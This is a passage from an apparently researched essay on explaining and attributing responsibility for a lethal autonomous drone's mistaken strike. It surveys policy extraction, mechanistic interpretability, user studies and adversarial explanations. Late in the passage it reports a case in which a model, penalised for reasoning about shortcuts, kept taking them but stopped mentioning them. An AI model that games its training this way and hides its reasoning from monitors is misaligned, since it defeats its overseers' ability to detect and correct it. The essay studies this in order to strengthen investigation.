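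The formula can give a more dangerous weapon a smaller share. A drone that destroys the truck with its only missile gets a share of 1. A drone that destroys it with the first of two missiles, and would have fired the second if the first had missed, gets only 1/2, because its unused second shot counts as a background action. Triantafyllou and colleagues don't count an agent's own background actions, so both drones get 1.

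They also replace the highest fraction with a weighted average over all the causes of the outcome. A cause in which the agent took no part counts as 0, so the average reflects how many of the causes involved the agent:

$$\frac{\sum_c b_c\, \dfrac{m_c}{k_c}}{\sum_c b_c}$$

Here $k_c$ is the corrected count for cause $c$, and $b_c$ is its weight. The investigator has to choose the weights, and this choice can decide who gets most of the blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues analysed one match of a card game in which teams of two bid for prizes. They found 19 combinations of causes and background conditions for one team's failure to win. As they used weights that took more of this information into account, the larger share of responsibility moved from one player to the other.

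The main test covered 250 games, 50 for each of five deck sizes. In half of the games where the team made 12 moves, Halpern and Pearl's definition wrongly included at least two moves in a cause, judged by the rule about what agents knew. Correcting such errors could change the two players' shares by a combined 50 percentage points or more. These results show that the choice of definition matters, but there are no independently correct shares to compare them with.

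Shares like these would not settle liability. If ten drones fire at once and any one missile would have been enough, each drone gets a share of 1/10, but the state that launched all ten is responsible for the whole attack. The shares would be more useful if the drones came from different manufacturers or belonged to allied states. Investigators could also count human decisions, such as the order to launch, as actions. This would show whether a commander's order contributed to the strike, but command responsibility also depends on what the commander knew or should have known.

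For a real swarm, the calculation would be difficult. Triantafyllou and colleagues assumed that they knew every player's policy and all the random noise. They searched every alternative set of moves, and considered only causes and background conditions with at most four actions in total. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) reduces the computation with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the most promising alternatives. Investigators would still need records, including those of drones that never fired. Without its log, they could not know that drone B had been about to strike.

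## Can the network be turned into rules, or read from the inside?

An investigator can replay the strike with a thousand altered inputs and see what the policy does with each, but this gives no general account of how it chooses targets. Researchers have tried to get one by training a simpler model to imitate the network, and by working out what the numbers inside the network represent. Designers can also make the policy readable from the start.

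### Training a tree to imitate the policy

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the engine is hotter than 60 °C, that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, the best-known method for turning a policy into such a tree. They wanted to prove that a policy was safe, which is much easier for a tree than for a network. VIPER works in four steps:

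1. Let the network control the agent, and record the action it chooses in each state.
2. Train a tree to predict those actions.
3. Let the tree control the agent, and record what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the data, train a new tree, repeat many times, and keep the best tree.

The third step is necessary because an imperfect tree gets into situations that the network would have avoided, and the first set of records doesn't cover them.

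VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive. The weight of a state is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of the state if the agent follows the network. Subtracting the Q-value of the worst action gives the most that a wrong choice could cost. If the network has no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. For the truck, the weight is $\ln 0.70 - \ln 0.05 = 2.64$. On an empty road where the drone gives its three actions probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, it is only 0.29. The truck step is therefore about nine times as likely to appear in the tree's training data.

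*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which turns policies into rules in the programming language Prolog, uses the gap between the two highest action scores as another substitute in its version of VIPER. For the truck, that gap is 1.03. None of these weights measures harm in the legal sense. If the designers penalised civilian deaths lightly, the tree's training will also give little weight to mistakes about civilians.

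The trees can perform as well as the network, or nearly so. On Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree of 769 nodes from a network with a perfect score, and the tree also scored perfectly. Without the weighting, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189.

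Nobody can keep a tree of 9,757 nodes in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always list the conditions that led a VIPER tree to an action, but cannot work through a deep tree by hand. This is less of a problem for an investigator who has a single strike to explain. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15, but any one decision depends on at most 15 conditions, which a lawyer could read in a few minutes.

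Those conditions may not describe the network. Bastani and colleagues also extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong. The tree played perfectly in testing, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wobbled and could miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, so an investigator who had read only the tree would have wrongly attributed it to the network.

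### When 99% agreement is not enough

Researchers usually report how often a decision tree and a network choose the same action, but this average can be nearly useless for a weapon. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, for example, measures this agreement over 20,000 steps not used in training.

A tree can agree with the drone's policy on 99% of 100,000 recorded steps and still be wrong about every strike. That leaves 1,000 steps where it is wrong, and only 200 of the steps might be strikes. In that case, a tree that never strikes but matches the policy on every other step would agree on 99.8% of all steps.

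VIPER's weighting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If each strike counts nine times as much as any other step, strikes make up 1.8% of the weighted data instead of 0.2%. The tree that never strikes would still be right on 98.2% of the weighted data.

An expert should therefore report agreement on strikes separately, stating how many of the network's strikes the tree reproduces and how many of the tree's strikes the network would also have made. Even if the tree reproduces all 200 of the network's strikes, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. This assumes that the strikes are independent, and 200 consecutive frames of one attack would provide much less evidence.

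A tree can also match the network's decisions while relying on different inputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so the simple model could have matched the scores even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history.

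If only launchers had people beside them in training, as in the attribution example, a tree could likewise test for people even though the network ignores them. Investigators should therefore change each condition on the tree's path in turn, replaying the network's decision each time.

### Programs, graphs and selected episodes

Programs, like trees, can be readable substitutes for the network. *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis* (2018) describes PIRL, a method that searches a small, restricted language for programs that behave like the network and keeps the one that earns the most reward. This makes sense for someone who wants a good controller, but not for an investigator. A program that did not fire on the water truck might earn more reward than the network did, but it would be a worse account of why the network fired.

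A graph can give an overview of a whole mission. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) groups states into "abstract states" and draws arrows between them that show how often the agent moves from one to another. If the drone was near a hot vehicle 500 times and released a missile on the next step 150 of those times, the arrow between those two abstract states gets a probability of 0.30. But if "near a hot vehicle" covers both launchers and trucks, the 0.30 is an average over both and doesn't show how often the drone fired when it was near each kind.

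People can also watch examples. Since nobody can review a policy's behaviour in every state, researchers use software to pick a small number of clips. *From Actions to Words* (2025) explains the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which runs the agent in simulation and keeps the moments with the highest importance:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

This equals VIPER's weight whenever the network picks the action with the highest Q-value. In the earlier table, striking the truck had a Q-value of 4.8. If aborting had a Q-value of 0, the moment's importance is 4.8.

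To avoid five clips of the same thing, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one it has already kept, and retains the more important of the two. For a weapon, this could remove the strike on the truck from the summary. A strike on a real launcher would look much like it and might have an importance of 9, so the launcher clip would replace the truck clip. *I Don't Think So* (2021) makes the related point that two agents of very different ability can have similar summaries if they act alike at the important moments. Investigators would do better to use the simulator to find every strike on a civilian vehicle.

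### Inside a game-playing network

Instead of imitating the network, mechanistic interpretability tries to explain its behaviour by identifying what its internal numbers represent and how they affect one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the field's main concept, the circuit, as a graph of components that work together across layers to produce a behaviour. In related work in the 1990s, researchers sorted the internal states of small networks with memory into groups and described the networks as simple machines that moved between those groups.

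In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied an agent that played CoinRun, the platform game in which other researchers' agents later ran past the coin. The network receives one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time and has no memory. In the third of its five convolutional layers, they found combinations of numbers that responded to particular objects, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They then used feature attribution to measure how each object changed the network's estimate of its chance of success.

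The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one failure, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw until the agent was in the air and could no longer avoid it. They also found moments when the network detected objects that were not there. It once detected a coin where there was only a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to be next to a wall, which raised the estimate from 95% to 98% for one step. Investigators of the truck strike would be looking for this kind of error, in which the network detected a launch tube where there was a water tank.

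To test their interpretation, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights by hand to remove its response to buzzsaws. The agent then failed because of buzzsaws in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because they predicted a specific change in behaviour and then produced it.

The edit was still incomplete. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, buzzsaws caused it to fail in 32.2% of levels, so the edited network must have had some other way of detecting them. An expert could run into the same problem with the drone. If removing the "launcher" response lowers the strike probability only from 0.70 to 0.45, something the expert hasn't found is still contributing.

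Hilton and colleagues found more readable features in agents that had trained on more levels. Two researchers rated the features, and on average they judged about 20% interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The agents trained on 100 levels also completed fewer than 65% of levels they had not seen. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis that interpretable features depend on diverse training "highly unproven". If it is right, a drone trained in a simulator with little variety would be both more likely to attack the wrong vehicle and harder to understand afterwards.

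### Plans inside Sokoban agents

An investigator might also want to know whether the drone's network already contained a plan to strike before the drone had a clear view of the truck. Research on the puzzle game Sokoban shows that a network can contain plans and that researchers can sometimes read them. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

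Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied an agent that had learned from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game. Earlier work had found that such an agent solved more puzzles when given extra computing steps at the start. *Pacing Outside the Box*, the researchers' own account, reports that the agent often paced before starting a puzzle, probably to get more of these steps. This looked like planning, but behaviour alone could not show whether it was.

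Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself inside the network of an agent that pushed boxes to targets on an 8-by-8 grid. For each square, a simple classifier called a linear probe took the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for that square and predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. These probes did far better than probes given only the game board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the agent had more time to compute.

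A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the agent might not use it. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one, and changed the numbers inside the network:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the list of numbers for one square and $w_k$ is the list of weights the probe learned for prediction $k$. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. With this change in the third layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of attempts. When the choice was where to push a box, it took the long route in 80.6%. With random weights of similar size, it took the long route in 27.8% of attempts when walking, though this varied widely between sets of weights, and in 4.1% when pushing a box.

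Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan without probes. They sorted the network's 96 internal channels, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number means the agent or a box will later move off that square in a particular direction. They also found the weights that extend a route forwards from the box and backwards from the target. When a route reaches a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, so another can form.

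Wiping the memory of the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Altering the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next move in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 20.7% for an earlier probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlated with the plan. An expert witness who relied on a probe could likewise mistake a correlated channel for part of the plan.

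This is among the most complete accounts of a trained policy, but 21 of the 96 channels still have no explanation. Sokoban is also unusually easy to study because the agent sees the whole board, nothing happens by chance, and the network's internal values are arranged in a grid that matches the squares. The layer that turns the plan into an action has about 0.8 million parameters, tiny by current standards. A drone's camera image has no such squares, so researchers would have to guess what form the policy's plans take before they could look for them.

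### Robot policies in 2026

Researchers now apply similar methods to vision-language-action models, which are much larger networks that control robot arms. These models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. OpenVLA, one of the models they study, has about 7 billion parameters. It learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, so it isn't a deep RL policy, but an investigator would have much the same difficulty reading it.

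Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, come closest to an investigation after a failure. A single internal number in these models usually mixes several concepts, so they train a sparse autoencoder to separate them. It rewrites each list of internal numbers $x$ as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$$

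Here $u_i$ is a direction, $b$ is a constant, and $\alpha_i$ measures how active the direction is. Training keeps nearly all the $\alpha_i$ at zero, so only a few directions are active at a time. The researchers name a direction with a description, such as "bowl grasped", only if the description is true at least 90% of the time the direction is active, and they check the name again on new attempts.

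They give the example of a gripper that closes before it reaches a bowl. Someone watching can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, they conclude that the policy decided to close too early. The same question arises for a drone whose network maps pixels directly to actions. If "strike next" was active without "launcher ahead", the decision was probably at fault. If both were active, the network probably mistook the tank for a launcher.

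The results so far would not support testimony of that kind. The named directions were good at detecting that an attempt was going wrong, but diagnoses written from them identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and 3 of 8 cases with a physical robot arm.

A direction's name can also be misleading. The researchers tested names by holding a direction at a high value while the simulated robot moved. In OpenVLA, 12 of 14 motion directions moved the arm the way their names suggested. In another model, π0.5, the direction named for movement along the positive x-axis was active when the arm was about to move that way, but holding it high pushed the arm the other way and reduced the share of steps in the positive direction from 36% to 6%. The researchers have not yet run this test on the physical robot, although *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action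 Models* (2026) reports steering a model on hardware through its internal numbers.

There may also be no short list of features to show a court. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) switched features off one at a time. In OpenVLA, three features accounted for nearly all of the loss in performance, but in π0.5 the loss was not concentrated in a few features.

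### Policies that are readable from the start

Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use readable models instead. An explanation that matched the network perfectly could replace the network. One that matches 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and nobody knows in advance which cases those are. Anyone looking for a fault then has to check both the network and the explanation.

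Rudin calls it a myth that readable models perform worse, at least for structured data, where each input has a natural meaning. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. But these are one-off predictions, and a drone has to make a long series of decisions that affect one another.

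Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested the idea on nine Atari games with agents called SCoBots. Each agent starts from a list of the objects on the screen, computes relations such as distance and speed, and uses a decision tree to choose its action. The researchers train a small network and convert it into the tree, much as VIPER does, but the tree then plays the game in the network's place, so it no longer matters whether the two agree.

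This exposed a fault in agents trained on Pong, one of the most studied games in the field. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can play well by tracking the paddle. Ordinary deep RL agents scored highly, and their saliency maps looked sensible, but when the researchers hid the opponent, a deep agent could not catch the ball. With SCoBots, they could see in the tree that the agent relied on the paddle, remove the opponent's position from the relations it could use, and train it again. Someone who read the drone's tree before launch could likewise notice a branch that led straight from a hot engine to a strike.

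Across the nine games, SCoBots scored about as well as the ordinary deep agents or better. Trees do worse on some other tasks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares networks with trees extracted from them, limited to a size of 1,024:

| Simulated task | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming robot (Swimmer) | 355 | 355 |
| Balancing a pole (CartPole) | 500 | 488 |
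| Landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) | 149 | 233 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees match or beat the networks on the simpler tasks but score about half as much on the two that require coordinating several joints. The limit on tree size probably causes part of that loss, since VIPER's half-cheetah tree, with 9,757 nodes, kept 96% of its network's score. Extracting a tree from a network may also be the wrong way to get a readable policy. *SPOT* (2025) suggests training trees directly for reward instead.

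These methods are harder to apply to raw sensor data. The researchers gave SCoBots a list of the objects on the screen. VIPER's Pong tree also used positions and speeds instead of pixels, and *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that VIPER does not scale well to inputs with many dimensions. Saulières describes a tree that uses the game's sprites (the small pictures that make up its objects) and their positions. A camera image of a road has no sprites, so a drone would need a neural network to turn the image into a list of objects.

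A drone with a readable policy might have applied two tests, "engine hot" and "launcher-like shape", before firing at the water truck. A lawyer could tell at once from these tests that the drone had not checked for people. To find out why the water tank counted as a launcher, investigators would still have to examine the vision network using saliency maps, altered images and internal features, as they would for an opaque policy.

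## Do explanations help people find out what went wrong?

Most of the methods described so far produce a coloured map, a table of Q-values or a list of internal features, which someone has to interpret. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with students and computer games. In these tests, explanations improved people's descriptions of an agent more than their predictions of what it would do, and even people who were given explanations missed most of the faults.

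### Saliency maps and reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack something in one of the four quarters of a map. Participants predicted its choice and then saw what it did. The first group saw only the choice and its effect on the score. The second group also saw saliency maps, the third also saw bars that split each action's Q-value by kind of reward, and the fourth saw both. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

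The group that saw both types of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw none. Neither type alone produced a significant improvement.

The bars also revealed a fault in the agent. Its Q-values predicted heavy losses from hitting its own side, even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent seemed to attack its own side only when it had no alternative. This happened because the agent had tried random actions while it learned. Some of these hit friendly units, and the predictions still included such losses after the random actions had stopped. Only 8 of the 124 participants noticed the fault, and all 8 had seen the bars.

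The drone's table of Q-values could contain the same error. Part of the −0.2 that "keep searching" received for civilian harm might come from random shots the drone fired only in training. An investigator who didn't know this would conclude that the network predicted harm to civilians later in the mission.

Participants did not get better at predicting the agent's choices as they saw more explanations. At three of the decision points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. Some people with both tried to consider everything they had seen, while someone with neither simply guessed, correctly, that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. When the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, as a strike on a water truck would be, every group did worse than random guessing. But participants predicted each decision before seeing its explanation, whereas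 an investigator would have the explanation of the disputed strike from the start.

The researchers told participants that a saliency map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", but the maps showed how much a Q-value changed when software altered an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy. An expert who used the eyeball comparison in court could lead the court to infer that the drone had looked at the people and fired anyway.

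People can also do well in a user study by trusting a misleading explanation. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people watched a Pac-Man agent, saw saliency maps of the objects on the screen and explained the agent's moves. One measure of success was whether their explanations agreed with the maps, so someone could do well by describing whatever the map highlighted, even if the agent had moved for another reason.

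### The Army's review procedure

In the mid-1970s the US Army devised the after-action review, a discussion held after an exercise about what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and how to improve. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts it for one person assessing an AI agent. A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's objective. For each decision, the reviewer states what should happen, watches what happens, explains why it happened, and suggests changes. The reviewer then draws general lessons from all the decisions.

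They tried the procedure with 11 students and then with another 22. The students reviewed an agent that played a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II and chose its purchases by predicting the next two states of the game. In the second study, one group could see these predictions, while the other saw only the value of each possible action. The first group made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, nine of which reported a flaw or a confusing explanation. The second group made 20, four of which did so. In all four, the students disagreed with the agent's strategy, for example by asking why it had left money unspent. Students who could see the predictions also checked them against the game and found that some were wrong.

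Investigators of the truck strike might be in the second group's position. A network that only maps observations to action probabilities doesn't predict future states, so the investigators would have no predictions to compare with what happened.

Several students in the first study were certain they knew the agent's long-term plan, but the explanation could not have shown one because the agent looked only two states ahead. In the second study, 10 of the 21 students whose screen recordings survived only panned and zoomed the diagram, so they saw only the branches the designers had chosen to display.

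Neither study included people who worked without the procedure. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) compared people who used it with people who didn't. The 65 participants had played strategy games but had no training in AI. They all saw the same explanations, and a coin toss determined who used the procedure. Their task was to find problems in an agent that they knew would lose.

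The researchers had identified ten faults in two of the agent's decisions. One fault was that the agent predicted the enemy would have two units of a certain type in the next round, although the enemy had only one building that could produce them, and it produced one per round. Another was that the agent gave itself a 0.1% chance of winning after one purchase and more than 99% after an almost identical one.

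| Average per participant | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Faults found as a share of problems reported | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The procedure almost tripled the share of faults that people found. Khanna and colleagues describe its users as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but this figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the two shares. People who used the procedure also spent significantly more time on the task, which may explain some of the improvement.

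Even with the procedure, the average participant reported 13 problems and found only two or three of the ten faults. The other reports were mistaken, repeated a fault already reported or described something not on the list. A false report about a game wastes some of an engineer's time, but in a criminal investigation it could direct suspicion at the wrong person.

A real investigation could be harder or easier than this task. The researchers made the faults easier to find by exaggerating some of them, because people in pilot tests had rarely found the subtle ones, and by removing large parts of the agent's search tree that were irrelevant to the faults. Participants could also use the rules of the game to recognise an impossible prediction, while there are no such rules for how much weight a drone should give to engine heat. But participants had only two hours and no technical training, and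 could not rerun the agent with altered inputs. War-crimes investigators might have months, expert help and a working replay, though their records might be incomplete and an army might dispute their conclusions.

Khanna and colleagues also did not ask participants which of the ten faults, if any, had lost the game, so they could score perfectly without identifying the cause of the defeat. Because all participants had the explanations, the experiment measured the benefit of the procedure, not of the explanations.

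AI experts have also used similar explanations. In the case study in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), they picked games that the agent had lost and looked for moments when its predicted chance of winning dropped sharply. One error they found showed that the agent had not fully learned some key constraints of the game. This is a good way to find some flaw in an agent, but an investigator has to explain one particular strike, and the agent's predictions may not have dropped sharply around it. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues added visual analytics to the review procedure so that people could use it for agents in more complex environments.

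### Simulated air combat

The explanation research closest to a military setting uses simulated aircraft. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) adapts several explanation methods to air combat between teams of agents. According to SUPSI, a Swiss university of applied sciences, the work concerns systems that manage an entire fleet of aircraft and won a best paper award at a NATO symposium.

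Selmonaj and colleagues want to link the agents' tactics to reasoning that people can understand, for use in strategic planning and training military personnel. In their abstract, they report insights into the agents' behaviour but mention no test of whether the explanations were right. Other researchers have split a dogfighting agent's Q-values by type of reward to show which type dominates in each tactical position. They simplified the fight from three dimensions to two to make the agent easier to explain.

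Pilots could judge whether such explanations matched their own tactics, but a match would show only that the explanations were plausible. To test whether the explanations were faithful to how an agent makes decisions, researchers could train one with a known bad habit and see whether the explanations revealed it. According to the published account, test pilots, rather than an explanation method, found the bad habit of Shield AI's agent.

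### Explanations in words

Many people would prefer an explanation in a sentence to one in a map or a table. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with ten practitioners who used explanation methods in their work. One had trained a decision tree to imitate a game-playing network, and called the resulting explanations, such as "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B", useless. When the agent did something more sophisticated, the explanations were obviously wrong. Another practitioner said it was hard to tell a bad decision from a good one that people did not understand.

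A third practitioner described a self-driving car that often hit other cars in roundabouts. The explanations indicated that the car was treating a roundabout as an intersection and failing to find the traffic lights. The developers added a separate module for roundabouts. The practitioner didn't say whether there were fewer collisions afterwards. A drop would have been evidence that the explanation was right.

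Wu and colleagues then built a system called LangXRL, which calculates how a decision would change if the agent had not observed a particular object and what that object was doing. It collects the results in a graph of influences and translates the graph into sentences. Users can also edit what the agent observed and see how its behaviour changes. In a test with seven developers and seven users of their systems, the developers found 20.9% more abnormal behaviours and limitations than with an existing method. People working with an agent also did 25.1% better in a driving task and 16.9% better in StarCraft II. With only seven developers, one or two unusually observant people could have produced much of the 20.9% increase. But the sentences come from tests on the agent that someone else could repeat.

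Large language models can write more fluent accounts. *From Actions to Words*, for example, uses one to summarise an agent's behaviour from a record of what it observed and did. Given the truck log, such a model might write, "The drone identified a launcher and struck it." But the log would not show whether the policy had relied on shape or almost entirely on engine heat, so any reason the model gave would be a guess. The model would be more useful if investigators gave it replay results and required it to cite one for every causal claim.

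### Policies that write out their reasoning

Some AI agents are language models that write out reasoning before they act. A flight controller that decides 30 times a second is unlikely to do this, but a system that chooses targets could. It might write, "The vehicle has a launch tube. There are people nearby, but the target is valuable. Strike." Unlike a language model's later account of another policy, this text would come from the network that made the decision. It would be written before the strike and could have influenced the decision, so a court might be tempted to treat it as testimony.

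*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a mistake in a training run. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts in its tasks, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

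If a weapon's designers penalised reasoning that mentioned a risk to civilians, hoping to make the weapon more careful, training could remove those mentions without preventing the strikes. An investigator who found no mention of civilians in the log therefore could not rule out that their presence had affected the decision. Designers could also penalise reasoning by accident, as Google did. Investigators would need the training records to find out whether anything had rewarded or penalised the written reasoning.

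The 11.2% also shows that the reasoning was incomplete even without the misplaced penalty. But most shortcuts did appear in the text, so what a model writes can still be valuable evidence. If the drone's log included "This may be a water truck" just before the strike, investigators would have a strong lead. They could test it by deleting the sentence, or replacing it with "This is a water truck", and letting the model continue. If the model still chose to strike every time, the sentence probably had little influence on the decision. Someone who read the sentence later would learn of the risk, but not what anyone knew at launch.

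### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether investigators can find the true cause of a strike like the one on the water truck. Researchers could run one in a simulator, where they can choose the cause themselves. In one version of the drone, the vision software would mistake water tanks for launch tubes. In another, training would have taught the policy to attack anything hot. In a third, a person would have entered the wrong target settings. Some versions should have no fault in the network, to test whether investigators blame it anyway.

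Each team would get the records that a real drone might leave, with some missing. Half the teams would have explanation tools, and the others would have only the logs and a working replay. The researchers would score each team on whether it found the true cause, how often it blamed something harmless, and whether its confidence matched its accuracy.

Researchers have already done parts of this experiment. Khanna and colleagues scored people against a list of known faults. Olson and colleagues asked people to name the flaw in a Space Invaders agent, but the flaw was consistent and people could watch it on video, rather than having to reconstruct a single event from damaged records.

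*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses counterfactual replay to measure how well failures of AI agents can be diagnosed afterwards and prevented during a run. In the live test, an AI supervisor watches another agent work in a simulated office and may replace one of its actions just before it becomes irreversible. The agent then continues by itself. The test penalises the supervisor for interfering with a run that would have succeeded and for letting the agent make a mistake. An experiment on the drone could likewise penalise investigators for missing the true cause and for blaming the wrong one.

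Cost may be one reason why nobody has done this. Suppose that teams without explanation tools found the true cause in 40% of cases and teams with them in 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.4)^2} \approx 94$$

investigations in each group, or nearly 190 in total. Giving each team several cases would reduce the number of teams, although the researchers would have to allow for some teams being better than others. A smaller experiment could still reveal a serious problem, for example if most teams blamed the network when the real cause was a person's target settings.

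## Can an explanation be relied on when the party producing it has something to lose?

The researchers who ran these studies wanted people to find the faults. After a real strike, the explanation would probably come from the army that launched the drone or the company that built it, because they have the network and the logs. Either could lose a court case over what the explanation shows.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that such explanations are of very limited use when the party giving them and the party receiving them have opposing interests. Their main example is a bank that has to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. The applicant may use the answer to challenge the decision, so the bank has no incentive to reveal how its software works. A complicated network also has no single true reason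 for its decision, so the bank can choose among many plausible explanations, and the applicant cannot check the choice. Explanations can also be deliberately manipulated, but the argument does not depend on that.

The paper is about software that uses tabular data to make decisions about people, not about reinforcement learning policies, so each of its premises needs checking against the truck case.

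### An army explaining its own strike

The army and the driver's family have opposing interests in court. But the army also needs to know the real cause, because its other drones may be running the same software. A report its engineers wrote for each other in the week after the strike is therefore likely to be better evidence than one its lawyers commissioned for a trial. Bordt and colleagues add that people have more reason to explain honestly if they will have to give more explanations later, since a false one would make others trust them less. The army would therefore have more reason to be honest with an ally that flies the same drone and would ask for many explanations than with the family, who would ask for only one.

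The attackers may also disagree among themselves. The manufacturer would prefer to blame the target settings, while the officer who entered them would prefer to blame the network. If both have access to the network, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

The premise that there is no single true reason holds for shares of responsibility, since the marginal and conditional methods gave the people near the truck 0 and 0.217 for the same decision. But a precise question about the network has one answer. If replaying the decision with a cold engine gives a strike probability of 0.40, that is a fact about the policy, and an army and a claimant who run the same replay will get the same number.

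The freedom to choose is easy to demonstrate with Shapley values, which depend on the situations used for comparison. Here are the marginal shares for the strike under three choices, assuming that heat and shape are unrelated:

| Comparison situations | Engine heat | Launcher-like shape |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Only vehicles with hot engines | 0 | 0.50 |
| Only vehicles with a launcher-like shape | 0.20 | 0 |

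An army could use the hot vehicles and testify that the drone had responded entirely to the shape of a launcher, while a claimant could use the launcher-shaped vehicles and testify that it had responded entirely to heat. Neither would have miscalculated or hidden any data. Bordt and colleagues show the same effect in a toy example with two groups of people, where switching from one group to the whole dataset moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

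Counterfactuals give the party explaining a decision just as much choice. In a credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. In the truck case, an army could say that the drone would have favoured searching if the driver had let the engine cool. The drone would also have favoured searching if the designers had deducted 8 points for each civilian harmed instead of 2. Both statements can be true, but the first directs attention to the driver and the second to the designers.

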